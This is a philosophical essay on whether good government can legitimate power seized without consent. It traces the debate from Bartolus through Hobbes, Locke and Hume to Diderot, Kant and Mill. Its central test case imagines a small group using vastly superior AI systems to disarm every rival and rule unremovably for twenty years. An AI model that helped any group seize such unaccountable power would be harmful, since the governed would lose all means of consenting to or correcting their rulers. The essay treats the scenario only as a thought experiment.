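# Whether good outcomes can legitimate authority acquired without consent

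## The question, the terms and a test case

The problem of unauthorized rule arises when someone takes power without the consent of the people they will rule, whether by conquest, a coup or some quieter route, and then governs well. Can governing well give them a right to rule that they lacked at the start? Philosophers who lean towards yes are usually instrumentalists, who think the right to rule ultimately depends on the results of rule. Their opponents hold the procedural view that it depends at least partly on how people choose their rulers and make decisions. Political philosophers have argued about this since at least the sixteenth century. Advanced AI has given the problem a new form, because a small group with AI systems far better than everyone else's might one day seize power with almost no violence and then govern competently.

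### Power, belief and right

A de facto authority is a body that issues commands and gets most people to obey them, whether or not it has any right to. An example is a junta that runs the ports, collects taxes and keeps order. Legitimacy is the moral right to rule, and obedience alone cannot establish it.

People's belief that a ruler has a right to power is distinct from both the power and the right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) defines a de facto authority as one that people obey because many of them, or some important group such as its officials, think it has the moral right to rule. That fits nearly every state in history, because a ruler needs soldiers, clerks and tax collectors, and cannot coerce them all at once. But the definition would be better without the belief, because a ruler who enforced orders by machine might need very few believers.

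Social scientists mostly study the belief itself, and they often call it "legitimacy" too, which causes much confusion. The usage comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), he described the state as a relation of men dominating men by means of legitimate violence, and explained that "legitimate" meant "considered to be legitimate". He thought that people accept a ruler for one of three reasons: the order has been there a long time, they have faith in the ruler personally, or they trust the legality of the rules. Weber used the concept to explain behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he held that faith in a social order makes behaviour more stable than self-interest or habit does.

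Weber's concept is best called perceived legitimacy, and a survey can measure it. If four-fifths of a population tell a pollster that their government has the right to rule, its perceived legitimacy is high. This doesn't settle whether the government has that right, since the respondents may be frightened, misinformed or wrong. Some theorists think this separates belief from moral justification too sharply. The political theorist David Beetham argued that power is legitimate when people's own beliefs can justify it, which is a stricter test than whether they believe it is legitimate. A popular ruler could fail Beetham's test if people had misjudged how far the regime met their standards.

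Legitimacy also differs from justice, or at any rate most philosophers want to keep the two apart. John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate and unjust, but that just institutions are always legitimate. Philip Pettit rejects the second half of that. For Pettit a state is just if the social order it imposes promotes freedom for all its citizens, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way, so a perfectly just order that arrives in the wrong way is illegitimate. The disagreement matters here more than it may seem to. Anyone who defines legitimacy as a minimum of justice, as a few philosophers do, has gone a long way towards letting in the usurper who governs well, and has done so by definition. (Rawls has not: he counts political liberties as part of justice, so a benevolent dictator could not meet his standard.)

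### Three parts of the right to rule

The right to rule is really a bundle, and a ruler can hold some of it without the rest.

One part is permission to coerce. A ruler with this permission does no wrong by issuing orders and backing them with force. Permission alone puts no duty on anyone else, so people may still dodge the orders or compete with the ruler for the job.

Another part is a claim not to be interfered with or replaced. If a ruler has this claim, other people have a duty to let it govern, but not necessarily a duty to obey it. For example, foreign governments have a duty to leave a legitimate state alone, though its traffic laws do not bind them at home. Christopher Morris and William Edmundson, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites on this point, defend the idea that a state's own subjects might be in a similar position, with a duty not to interfere with it but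 no duty to obey it.

The last part is the power to create duties. When a legislature sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, drivers gain a duty to stay under 55 that they did not have before. This duty is political obligation, a moral duty to obey a ruler's commands because that ruler issued them. Philosophers call it content-independent because it comes from the source of the order and would hold for a range of different orders. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* notes that law reaches beyond morality and forbids some otherwise innocent acts. These cases are the clearest examples, because political obligation is the only moral reason to comply that the law itself can supply. Murder is a poor example because it was wrong before any government forbade it.

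Suppose the government of a besieged city flees and a militia captain takes over. Looters are killing people at night, so the captain declares a curfew. His patrols march home anyone they catch outdoors after ten, because in the dark they cannot tell looters from neighbours. Most people would grant that the captain does no wrong, since somebody has to stop the killing. But suppose a baker crosses his own walled yard at eleven to check his ovens. No patrol sees him and he endangers nobody. If the captain has the power to create duties, the baker does wrong just because the captain told him to stay in. If the baker does nothing wrong, the captain has permission to coerce people but lacks the power to oblige them. A separate question is whether the captain has any claim to stay in charge, which determines whether the neighbours may elect someone else to run the patrols.

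A 2014 post on the academic blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians suggests that the dominant position among philosophers who write on the subject may be that governments are permitted to force citizens to obey, but citizens have no duty to obey. The post also describes the reverse case, a pacifist theory on which everyone ought to obey a central council that may never use force. The post uses "legitimacy" to mean only the permission to coerce, and "authority" to mean the power to create duties. Allen Buchanan likewise ties legitimacy to justified coercion, while Joseph Raz ties legitimate authority to the power to give people new reasons for action. Two philosophers can therefore agree that a regime is legitimate but disagree about whether anyone has a duty to obey it.

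The split helps in assessing arguments from good results. The fact that the captain stopped the killing is a plausible reason to think that he may use force. It is much less obviously a reason why the baker must stay out of his yard, or why an equally able rival may not take over. An instrumentalist who wants to justify every part of the captain's authority has to argue for each one separately.

### Consent

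The traditional way to acquire the whole bundle at once is through consent, a voluntary act that authorizes a ruler. Consent works much like a promise, in that a person who gives it takes on a duty she did not have before. But she also gives the government the power to impose further duties on her by issuing orders. John Locke, the English philosopher who did most to make consent the basis of legitimate government, denied that this power could ever entitle a ruler to destroy, enslave or deliberately impoverish the subjects.

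Express consent is stated outright, as in an oath. Tacit consent is given through conduct, which can include silence. In the stock example, the chair of a board meeting proposes a date for the next meeting and asks for objections, and because nobody speaks, everyone has agreed. According to the American philosopher A. John Simmons, silence counts as consent only if everybody understands that it will, it is clear how and when to object, objecting is easy, and the consequences of dissent are not too harsh. The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer added a worry about who makes the proposal. If a window washer swung in through the boardroom window and proposed the same date, the board's silence would not be consent, because a window washer has no authority to propose meetings. If only someone who already has authority can turn silence into consent, an unauthorized ruler cannot gain authority that way.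 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that where nobody yet has authority, anyone may make a proposal, and a de facto ruler might obtain real consent by inviting objections that subjects could raise without fear.

Hypothetical consent is the consent people would give under suitable conditions. It is the only kind a usurper can claim on the day he takes power. Immanuel Kant used it to test laws, requiring that each be one to which everybody could have consented. Because nobody actually consents, Simmons and others think that hypothetical consent can show that an arrangement is reasonable but cannot authorize a particular ruler.

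### Title and exercise

Medieval writers on tyranny distinguished how a ruler acquired power (title) from how the ruler used it (exercise). Bartolus of Sassoferrato, a jurist who taught Roman law at Pisa and Perugia and died in 1357, made the distinction famous. He wrote, "Today all Italy is full of tyrants." The cities of northern Italy had long governed themselves through officials elected for short terms, but by his lifetime strongmen had taken over many of them, often by intimidating voters and making temporary offices lifelong.

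Bartolus's late treatise *On the Tyrant* distinguishes two kinds of tyrant. In *Tirannide e resistenza in Bartolo da Sassoferrato*, Moroni (2014) calls a ruler who lacks title a tyrant *ex defectu tituli*, and one who holds power by right but abuses it a tyrant *ex parte exercitii*. Moroni traces the distinction to Thomas Aquinas, who wrote that authority can fail to come from God because of how someone acquired it or because they use it badly. Szymańska (2021), in *Tyrania cicha i zawoalowana według traktatu De tyranno Bartolusa de Saxoferrato*, regards the two kinds as fundamental legal categories of tyranny.

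Bartolus's test of title was strict. According to Garnett and Ryan's *Introduction* to his political tracts (2024), he listed many ways of gaining power without title, including fear, duress, armed force, hiring a mob, keeping exiles away from the vote, and occupying the city's fortifications before an election. A majority obtained by these means did not count. He drew the principle from private law, which cancelled transactions made out of fear, and from a rule voiding the judgment of a magistrate who had forced a litigant to accept him as judge. Even a papal grant did not confer title if the pope had been too weak to refuse it, as Clement VI was when Taddeo Pepoli extorted one for Bologna.

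The test of exercise is whether a ruler acts for the common good or for private gain. Bartolus admitted that it was hard to apply. He said that almost every government will sometimes look tyrannical to somebody, and that several of the classic signs of tyranny were tactics that decent Italian governments needed to survive.

Medieval and early modern writers considered whether a bad title could become a good one. Aquinas allowed that people may repudiate a ruler who seized power by violence, unless the subjects or a higher authority have since recognized him. Bartolus taught that most Italian cities had usurped powers that belonged to the emperor, but he argued that a city had a valid claim to those powers if it could prove it had exercised them for long enough. He did not extend this argument to strongmen. Neither recognition nor the passage of time is the same as good government, which a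 later writer added as a consideration. In the years after the Saint Bartholomew massacres of 1572, an anonymous Huguenot pamphleteer who borrowed heavily from Bartolus held that just rule could in time make up for seizing power by violence. He still called such a ruler a tyrant without title, but thought him far less blameworthy than a lawful king who plundered his people.

The dispute centres on that pamphleteer's upright usurper, who lacks title to power but exercises it well. Clear real examples are rare. Most usurpers shed blood to take power, and most fail to govern well, so anyone who objects to them has several grounds and cannot easily tell which one the objection depends on.

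### The test case

A hypothetical ruler makes it possible to strip those other grounds away. Suppose that a small group gains control of AI systems far more capable than anybody else's, takes power, and rules for twenty years. Call it the AI-backed authority. Seven features define the case:

1. The group uses advanced AI to disarm all its rivals, governments included.
2. Almost nobody dies in the takeover.
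3. For the next twenty years there is no war.
4. Over the same twenty years, incomes double.
5. The authority respects personal freedoms. People speak, worship, travel and work as they choose.
6. The group asked nobody for authorization.
7. Nobody can dismiss the authority. There is no election, court or uprising that could remove it.

Features 1, 2 and 6 concern title, and features 3 to 5 concern exercise. Feature 7 fits neither heading well. A people could freely authorize a ruler it could never remove, and a usurper could submit to yearly votes of confidence, so objecting to feature 7 is different from objecting to feature 6.

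The benefits are large but not miraculous. Incomes that double in twenty years grow by about 3.5 per cent a year, a pace some countries have kept up for longer under ordinary human governments. The freedoms in feature 5 are personal and do not include any say in who governs.

The case deliberately leaves open what people think of the authority, why the group wanted power, and whether anything guarantees that the next twenty years will resemble the last. Defenders of different theories will want to fill in these details differently. The seven features establish that the AI-backed authority is a de facto authority, but not whether it may use force to back its orders, whether people would wrong it by trying to replace it, or whether someone who quietly breaks one of its harmless rules, as the baker broke the curfew, has done anything wrong.

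## 1651 to 1748: government by consent and Hume's reply

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, two years after the execution of Charles I. England's new government had taken power by war, and pamphleteers were arguing about whether the king's former subjects owed it obedience. Hobbes thought they did, because they had consented to it by living under its protection. Over the next century, John Locke tried to set a stricter standard for consent, and the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that consent had almost nothing to do with why people should obey a government.

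### Hobbes on submission from fear

Hobbes thought that without a government strong enough to keep the peace, everyone may do whatever seems necessary to stay alive, and the result is war. People escape by agreeing to obey. In the second part of *Leviathan*, he imagined each person telling every other that he gives up his right of governing himself to some man or assembly, provided the others do the same. Each of them then counts as having authorized whatever the sovereign does. Hobbes called this a commonwealth by institution. He thought someone could also gain the same power by defeating his enemies in war and sparing their lives on condition that they submit, which he called acquisition.

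In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, Hobbes argued that a promise made under threat of death can be binding, though most people would say it isn't. If an enemy captures a man and frees him in return for a promise of ransom, the man must pay unless a law forbids it. The promise is a contract because the man receives his life and the captor is to receive money. Fear was the man's motive for promising, but because it did not stop him from making the promise, it cannot excuse him from keeping it. A new fear that arises afterwards can excuse him. Hobbes applied the same rule to a weak prince who signs a bad peace with a strong one. He even held that a man who promises money to a thief must pay until the civil law releases him.

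In chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, Hobbes argued that people who submit to a conqueror out of fear are obliged to obey him. People who set up a sovereign by agreement also act out of fear, in their case of one another. He pointed out that if fear cancelled the obligation, nobody in any commonwealth would have a duty to obey. He concluded that a conqueror has the same rights as a sovereign whom the people chose, and that a king who rules one nation by agreement and another by conquest has no greater claim on the conquered one.

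Hobbes denied that victory alone creates a right to rule. A captive in chains has promised nothing and may justly kill his captor and escape. He becomes obligated only when the victor trusts him with his liberty and he promises obedience in return. But Hobbes thought this promise could be tacit. In *A Review, and Conclusion*, the last section of *Leviathan*, he wrote that an ordinary subject may submit once the means of his life lie within the conqueror's garrisons, since his old sovereign no longer protects him. If he then lives openly under the new ruler's protection, he counts as having submitted, even if nobody asked him to swear. Hobbes applied the same idea to infants, who owe obedience to whoever feeds them because "every man is supposed to promise obedience" to a person with the power to save or destroy him.

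On these terms, a consent requirement excludes almost nobody who is strong enough to offer protection, because people count as consenting if they go on living under a ruler who protects them. Hobbes might as well have dropped consent and said that people owe obedience to their protector. He came close when he wrote that the whole book aimed to show "the mutuall Relation between Protection and Obedience". He even advised rulers who had won power by war not to make their subjects approve of that war. His reason was that scarcely any commonwealth had beginnings that could "in conscience be justified", and if the rights of English kings depended on the goodness of William the Conqueror's cause, perhaps nobody would owe them obedience.

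Hobbes did not think governing well gave a ruler any more right to rule, either. Protection matters because subjects submit to get it. Hobbes held that subjects authorize everything the sovereign does, so they cannot accuse even a bad ruler of injustice. They keep only a few rights that nobody can give away, such as resisting someone who comes to kill them. Even if the militia captain of the besieged city were a brute, he would have the full right to rule as soon as people lived openly under the protection of his patrols, and the baker would do wrong by crossing his yard after curfew.

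### Locke's traveller on the highway

Locke wrote in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that nobody can be "subjected to the political power of another, without his own consent". People who agree to form a community thereby agree to let its majority decide, but they bind only themselves. A father cannot promise on behalf of his son, who grows up as free as the father was. Locke also argued that a conqueror cannot gain lawful power by unjust force.

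Locke thought that people had excellent reasons to want a government, but that those reasons alone did not give it authority. Dietrich (2014), in *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority*, finds a clue to why in what Locke wrote about parents. Parents have authority over a child because the child cannot yet judge its own interests, and a father who neglects his children loses that authority. Competence and benefit justify the parents' power during childhood, but not once the child has grown up, even if the parents still know better.

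Locke said little about why an adult may refuse a government that would do her good. Dietrich suggests on his behalf that freedom includes the freedom to choose badly. Someone who smokes for decades despite the risks makes a mistake that affects his whole life, but other adults may not take charge of him for it. The comparison is imperfect, because a person who refuses to live under any law may endanger his neighbours as well as himself.

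Few people swear allegiance, so Locke also needed tacit consent. He argued that anyone who holds possessions in a government's territory, or enjoys any part of it, tacitly consents and must obey its laws for as long as the enjoyment lasts. He counted owning land, taking a lodging for a week and "barely travelling freely on the highway" as such enjoyment, and added that, in effect, being within the territory is enough.

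Locke gave express and tacit consent different consequences. A person who consents expressly becomes a permanent member of the commonwealth, unless its government collapses or expels him. A landowner who has consented only tacitly may sell the land, leave and join another commonwealth. A foreigner who lives in a country all his life must obey its laws but never becomes a member without an express promise. By that standard, most native-born people seem not to be members either, because they have made no such promise.

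The example of the traveller raises a worse problem. If using the road is consent, a usurper's subjects consent every time they walk to market, and Locke has excluded no more rulers than Hobbes did. Locke's account of land suggests a defence. The founders of a commonwealth put their land under its jurisdiction when they joined, so whoever uses that land later must accept the government's terms. Walking on the road counts as consent only because the government already has the right to set terms for using it. A usurper lacks that right because he seized the road. He is in the same position as the window washer who proposed a date to the board, whom nobody's silence could authorize.

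This defence denies legitimacy to usurpers, but it depends heavily on how the commonwealth began. Locke named Rome and Venice as governments founded by free agreement, and said other examples were scarce because governments are older than written records. He also wrote that arguing from what has been to what ought to be "has no great force".

### Hume's argument against the contract

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), Hume granted that the earliest people must have accepted their chieftains willingly, since no single man was strong enough to subdue a crowd. But he argued that this agreement was too old, and had been followed by too many conquests and changes of government, to still bind anyone. Almost every government on record, he wrote, had begun in usurpation, conquest or both.

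Hume also explained how so few could rule so many. A bold man at the head of an army or faction can dominate a people who outnumber his supporters a hundred to one if he stops the people from meeting. Even his own henchmen may want him gone, but none of them knows what the others intend.

Hume argued that even the supposed exceptions lacked general consent. In the Revolution of 1688, a majority of seven hundred men settled the English succession for nearly ten million people. In Athens, which he believed was the most extensive democracy in history, fewer than a tenth of the people bound by any law had voted for it. Hume called consent "the best and most sacred" foundation a government could have, but since so few governments had it, he concluded that there must be some other foundation.

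Hume then argued that staying in a country can imply consent only if a person thinks his allegiance depends on his choice, and most people believe they were born owing it. Many could not leave anyway. A poor peasant or artisan knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would drown if he left. It would be absurd to say that this man freely consents to the captain's authority by staying on board. Hume had already argued more generally in *Of the source of allegiance*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that a person can promise without speaking but must know that he is promising.

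Hume also imagines a usurper who banishes the lawful prince and rules for ten or twelve years with such discipline that nobody rebels or even murmurs, although the people detest what he did. Then the prince returns with a foreign army, and the people greet him with joy. They lived quietly under both men, so if residence is consent, they consented to both. Hobbes could accept that they owed obedience to each in turn. But anyone who, like Locke, wants consent to distinguish lawful princes from usurpers needs a better sign of it than living quietly.

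Most political philosophers now reject consent by residence. Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, defends it against the usual objection that consent must be voluntary, informed and intentional. A sign at a port terminal in Barbados told him that entering counted as consent to a search. He walked in only because he wanted to reach the city, but he thinks he still consented, and he concludes that consent need not be intentional. He also argues that it is enough if people should have known what staying meant, and that staying can be voluntary even for someone who could not have left.

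Puryear applies this last argument to liberal democracies. His example would not help a usurper, because the port authority presumably had a right to set conditions for entering its terminal, while a usurper, like the window washer, starts with no such right.

Hume's last argument would apply even if everybody had promised to obey. People have a natural instinct to perform some duties, such as caring for their children or pitying the unfortunate, but not to keep promises. They learn to regard promise-keeping as a duty because they see that they could not trade or cooperate without it. They learn to obey magistrates in the same way, by seeing that a large society falls apart if nobody does. Since the duty to keep promises itself rests on the needs of society, Hume thought those needs could justify the duty to obey directly, without a promise.

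### Who is owed allegiance

Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise* distinguishes the source of allegiance, its extent and its object (the person to whom people owe it). For Hume, the public interest is both the source of allegiance and its limit. In *Of the measures of allegiance* he argued that people submit to government for security and protection, and that their duty ends when a ruler's oppression becomes intolerable. His view of the object of allegiance was nearly the opposite of the claim that people owe it to whoever governs best.

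In *Of the objects of allegiance*, he compared government with property. Everyone gains from having secure possessions, but nobody's possessions would be secure if people kept reassigning each thing to whoever could use it best, because they would never agree on who that was. They would disagree just as much about which ruler best served the public, and the quarrel would destroy the peace they wanted a government for. So it is in people's interest to choose their rulers by some cruder test, and Hume listed five sources of title:

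1. Long possession, which he thought lay behind almost every established government. People soon accept a man's right to a horse or a suit of clothes, but a century is barely enough for a new government.
2. Present possession, which gives a right to whoever holds power if no one has held it for long. Most Roman emperors had no better claim.
3. Conquest, which resembles present possession but counts for more, because people admire conquerors and detest usurpers.
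4. Succession, by which people prefer the late monarch's son, partly for convenience and partly because their imagination connects him with the throne.
5. Positive law, when a legislature fixes the form of government and the line of succession. Its authority comes from one of the other four sources and is weaker than the original.

A ruler with all of these has the strongest possible title, unless the public good evidently demands a change. When these grounds conflict, Hume expected force to settle the matter more often than argument. He did not think present possession was enough to defeat long possession and established law, but it could decide between equal claims and sometimes let a weaker one prevail. Present possession gives a thief no such right, because a court can return a stolen coat peacefully, whereas changing rulers usually leads to bloodshed.

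Skill in governing is not on Hume's list. A usurper who has ruled for ten years has present possession whether his rule has been superb or mediocre.

### Does the argument refute consent theory?

In *Hume's Critique*, Edmundson (2025) attributes to Hume two main complaints about the consent theory. It contradicts common opinion, and it merely moves the question to why promises bind. The historical evidence alone cannot refute the theory. As Dietrich argues, Hume showed that hardly any state meets the consent requirement, but the requirement may still be correct. The consent theorist can answer that most states are therefore illegitimate. Modern philosophical anarchists accept much the same conclusion. In *Obligation, political*, Simmons (2019) describes it as the view that most citizens of even decent states have no political obligations.

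Hume replied that a moral theory must be false if its conclusions conflict with the opinion and practice of all nations. Most people may be wrong about astronomy, but he claimed that general opinion is the only standard in morals. His example was Locke's claim that absolute monarchy is not a form of civil government, even though people in much of the world lived under it and thought they owed it obedience.

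Hume's own observations weaken this reply. He wrote that in most countries the magistrate would imprison anybody who preached that government rests on consent. In the *Treatise* he added that politicians work hard to teach people that loyalty is a virtue, because politicians benefit from that loyalty. If rulers help to produce the opinion, it is poor evidence of their right to rule. The reply also comes close to treating perceived legitimacy as legitimacy, which would let a regime gain the right to rule by persuading people that it already had that right. Hobbes had rejected arguments of this kind a century earlier, on the grounds that even if people everywhere built their houses on sand, it would not follow that they should.

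The reply still has some force. If hardly any state has ever had the right to tax, the consent theorist must explain why evading taxes under a decent government seems wrong. She can say that the money pays for things other people need, but then evasion is wrong because it harms them, whether or not the government commanded payment.

The argument about promises is better, though it proves less than Hume wanted. Even if promise-keeping and obedience both rest on the needs of society, a promise still singles out a particular person, and Hume himself wrote that it does so "without any uncertainty". Society needs some government, but it does not follow that it needs this ruler rather than an equally able rival. A theorist who derives allegiance from a promise can therefore explain whom to obey, while Hume had to rely on possession, custom and law to do so.

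His case for a usurper therefore depends heavily on how much harm removing the usurper would do. Subjects have a strong reason to leave a usurper in place if removing him means civil war, but already holding power gives him little claim to keep it if they could replace him peacefully.

The baker is a harder case for Hume than for Hobbes. Hume thought that authority falls into contempt unless people obey exactly, but an unseen walk leads nobody to despise the captain. Hume observed in *Of the measures of allegiance* that people tend to keep following general rules where the reasons for them no longer apply. This may explain why the baker would feel guilty, but not why he would have done anything wrong.

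Hume let good results excuse a defect in a government's title to rule in some cases. He believed that if a legislature suddenly replaced an ancient constitution, few subjects would feel obliged to accept the new one "unless it have an evident tendency to the public good". He also thought Parliament had exceeded all ordinary authority when it deposed James II, but that a great and evident public good could justify such an act. The benefit has to be evident, because if people disputed it they would again quarrel over who governs best.

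## 1770s to 1861: the benevolent despot

Hume left skill in governing off his list of titles to authority because people would never agree on who had the most of it. Several eighteenth-century monarchs nevertheless justified absolute power by how well they used it, promising religious toleration, fairer courts and prosperity. Historians call this enlightened absolutism, or enlightened despotism. Denis Diderot, Immanuel Kant and John Stuart Mill objected to it for different reasons, even where the despot kept his promises. But Mill defended despotism over peoples he considered barbarous.

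### The king as servant

Frederick II of Prussia, who reigned from 1740 to 1786, gave the best-known statement of the idea. In *Forms of Government and the Duties of Rulers* (1777), he wrote that citizens had raised one of their own above the rest only for the services he could provide them, such as upholding the laws and defending the state. He called the ruler "merely the principal servant of the State", who should be able to account for his stewardship to the citizens at any moment.

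Frederick also argued that this servant should hold all the power himself. Ministers, he said, pursue different aims and undo their predecessors' work, and because the state does not belong to them, they have no real interest in its welfare. He compared a good government to a watch, in which all the wheels and springs serve the same purpose.

Unlike a servant's employer, Frederick's subjects could not demand the account he said he owed them or dismiss him if it was poor. His reasoning also implies something he did not conclude: if services are the only reason to put one man above the others, a king who governs badly has lost his claim, and an abler stranger has a better one. Frederick had inherited his throne, and in 1740 he invaded Silesia, whose people had not asked him to rule them.

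Salmonowicz (1979), in *Les philosophes du siècle des Lumières et le despotisme éclairé*, explains that many French philosophers welcomed benevolent despots for a time because they saw few alternatives. They thought a republic was either outdated or utopian, and that a weak king would probably fall under the nobility's control. Some hoped an absolute monarch would prepare the way for a constitutional monarchy by pushing through the reforms it needed.

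The physiocrats, a school of French economists, thought that natural laws governed society as strictly as they governed matter. They reasoned that a ruler who understood those laws would simply apply them, so he could have unlimited power without being arbitrary. Their colleague Mercier de la Rivière called this "legal despotism". Morellet, in *On relying on the power of evidence* (1767), objected that the ruler's own conviction is an unreliable safeguard. His conviction may weaken into doubt and eventually reverse, and he will then think the opposite laws just.

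Events damaged faith in the benevolent despot more than Morellet did. According to Salmonowicz, that faith faded among the philosophers after the Seven Years' War, which Frederick had started, and the first partition of Poland in 1772. By the late 1770s, almost all the philosophers in France were sceptical of absolute power or hostile to it.

### Diderot on the danger of a good reign

Diderot, the chief editor of the *Encyclopédie*, personally knew an enlightened despot, Catherine II of Russia. She bought his library, paid him a pension and invited him to St Petersburg, where he stayed from the autumn of 1773 until the following March and urged her to make reforms. According to the New Statesman (2019), she later recalled telling him that he worked on paper, which accepts everything, while "I, a poor empress, work on human skin". Her complaint about impatient advisers was fair, but Diderot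 objected mainly to despots who succeed.

In notes on the philosopher Helvétius, written around this time, Diderot argued that the arbitrary government of a just and enlightened prince is always bad. He thought the prince's virtues were dangerously seductive because they teach people to love and serve his successor, however wicked or stupid. He told Catherine that two or three such despots in a row would be among the worst things that could happen to a free nation. He thought three successive queens like Elizabeth I would have led the English into slavery without their noticing.

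Suppose the militia captain of the besieged city patrols it so well that the neighbours disband their own night watch. They stop meeting, and their children grow up thinking that safety is the captain's business. Then the captain dies and his brutal brother takes over the patrols. By governing well, the captain led the neighbours to give up their only protection against his brother. A worse captain would have kept them suspicious and organized, so they might have been able to stop the brother.

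This warning is a prediction that could be wrong. The good reign does harm only if a bad ruler eventually follows and the people could otherwise have resisted him. Cruelty can also break the habit of resistance, and a cruel despot's subjects suffer in the meantime.

Besides his prediction, Diderot thought that the extent of a ruler's power made him a despot, whatever he did with it, and that people had a right to oppose even a beneficial order. *La conception de la volonté générale chez Diderot* (1991) traces how he came to treat resistance to oppression as a natural, inalienable and sacred right. He believed that a people could depose a despot, though he warned against executing one. In his comments on Catherine's plan for a code of laws, he wrote that she had given up the name of despot but remained one. She read them in 1785, after his death, and was furious.

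### Kant on paternal government

Kant's objection applies even if every successor is as good as the first ruler. In *Theory and Practice* (1793), he called a government that is benevolent towards its people, as a father is towards his children, "the greatest conceivable despotism". Its subjects must wait for the ruler to judge how they ought to be happy, and they depend on his kindness for wanting them to be happy at all.

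He argues that public law exists to restrict each person's freedom just enough to make it compatible with everyone else's. Such laws cannot be based on happiness, because people disagree about what happiness is and change their minds about it. A ruler who legislates for happiness must therefore choose one conception of it and impose it on people who have their own. Since they are adults capable of having rights, this wrongs them, even if he chooses well and they end up happier.

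Diderot objects mainly to what subjects will suffer later, while Kant objects to how the ruler treats them now. Locke had used the same comparison between rulers and fathers when he argued that a father's authority ends once his child has grown up. But Kant did not conclude that a good ruler needs actual consent. He thought the original contract never happened, and he used it only as a test of hypothetical consent. A war tax that falls on everyone in proportion passes this test even if most people would vote against it, while one that exempts some landowners and burdens others of the same class fails.

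Kant did not forbid rulers to make a country rich. They may restrict imports or encourage population growth if this keeps the state strong enough to survive, but they may not make people happy against their will. A despot who raised incomes and left everyone free to decide how to live would mostly escape the charge of paternalism. The Kant Lexicon's *Despotism* separates that charge from another in his writings, that a government is despotic if the same person makes the laws and carries them out. Kant could make this second charge even against a king who did not interfere with his subjects' private happiness.

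But Kant denied that subjects may rebel against a despot of either kind. He argued that if the people and the ruler disagree about whether the ruler has broken the contract, neither can judge their own case, and that a right to resist would destroy the only condition in which anyone has secure rights. The people keep the freedom to criticize the ruler in print, and he can learn things he needs to know from their criticism. Robert S. Taylor, a political theorist, argues that Kant consistently supported enlightened absolutism as part of a transition to democratic self-government that the monarch himself would begin.

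Kant noticed how much success distorts judgements of those who seize power. If the revolutions that gave Switzerland, the Netherlands and Britain their admired constitutions had failed, he wrote, readers of history would regard the leaders as criminals who deserved to die, even though they would have acted on the same principles. If Kant is right, a usurper's good results are poor evidence that he was entitled to take power, though they may still be a reason to keep him.

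### Mill's good despot

John Stuart Mill, the English utilitarian, agreed with Frederick that results decide whether a form of government is good. The third chapter of his *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) opens with the old saying that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be ensured. Mill thought this a "radical and most pernicious misconception", but he first stated the case for it generously. He imagined a despot who makes good laws, repeals bad ones and puts the best people in every position of trust. Under this despot, the courts are as fair, the taxes as light and the administration as intelligent as the country's circumstances allow.

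Mill pointed out that this assumes a despot who is "not merely a good monarch, but an all-seeing one", correctly informed about every branch of government in every district despite having only twenty-four hours in a day. Failing that, he would have to pick out many honest and able officials, and a few good enough to supervise the rest without being supervised themselves. Mill then assumed, for the sake of argument, that such a man existed.

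The result, Mill wrote, would be one man of superhuman energy managing the affairs of "a mentally passive people". Few people bother to think about public questions when their thinking can have no effect. Under a good despot, scientists would still do science, officials would learn their trade, and families would look after their own business. Everyone else would know public affairs only as people know a craft whose tools they have never handled. Their feelings would narrow too, because people come to care about what they act for, and someone who never does anything for his country will stop caring about it. Mill expected such a nation to decline over a few generations, and perhaps to fall to a stronger despot or a more vigorous neighbour.

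A clever despot might try to prevent this by permitting a free press, local self-government and even elected councils, while keeping the final decision himself. Mill replied that a real public opinion would then form, and sooner or later the majority would oppose the despot. He would have to give way and become a constitutional king, crush the opposition, or live in permanent conflict with his people, which he would eventually lose. Mill also argued that any schooling that makes people more than machines makes them want to control their own actions, so a despot who truly educates his subjects prepares them to replace him.

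Mill concluded that in a country "at all advanced in civilisation" a good despotism does more harm than a bad one, because it weakens people's energies more. He thought the mild rule of Augustus left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius. Diderot's warning was similar, but Mill counted the loss of spirit as a harm in itself, even if no tyrant follows. In advanced countries, he accepted despotism only as a temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency, and only if the dictator used all his power to remove the obstacles to the nation's freedom.

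Mill is still arguing from outcomes. In his second chapter, he had made improvement in the people's own virtue and intelligence a main test of any government. The good despot provides good courts and light taxes but destroys another benefit, citizens' ability to think and act together. An instrumentalist can accept this argument because it broadens the list of results that matter while still judging governments by their results.

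The argument therefore depends on facts about character and on how much character is worth. A citizen of a large democracy who casts one vote among millions every few years gets little practice in governing. Mill saw this problem and relied on jury service and parish offices to teach people public spirit, but a despot could have those too. And if moving to representative government meant a civil war, someone would have to weigh the deaths against the improvement in character, and Mill gave no method for doing that.

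Mill also wrote that subjects who enjoy wide freedoms under an indulgent despot could never forget that he might take those freedoms back at any moment. They would be "legally slaves, though of a prudent, or indulgent, master". This remark is harder than the rest of the chapter to explain by results alone. Mill may have meant only that living with this knowledge is bad for people, but he could also have been objecting to the master's power itself, even if the master never uses it.

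### Mill's exception: the East India Company

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill called despotism a legitimate way of governing "barbarians", provided it aimed to improve them and actually did so. He thought peoples who could not yet learn from free discussion could only obey an Akbar or a Charlemagne, if they were lucky enough to find one. Akbar is an odd example, because he was a Mughal emperor of India, the country whose British government Mill spent his career defending.

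Mill applied the rule to colonies in chapter 18 of the *Considerations*. He thought that settler colonies such as Canada and Australia were ready to govern themselves, but that India needed a vigorous despotism to prepare it. He argued that a good native despot is a rare accident, but that a civilized nation ought to be able to supply good despots continually. He also thought that colonists went abroad to get rich and needed firm restraint, and that the British public knew little of India. So he wanted a body of experienced administrators to stand between India and Parliament.

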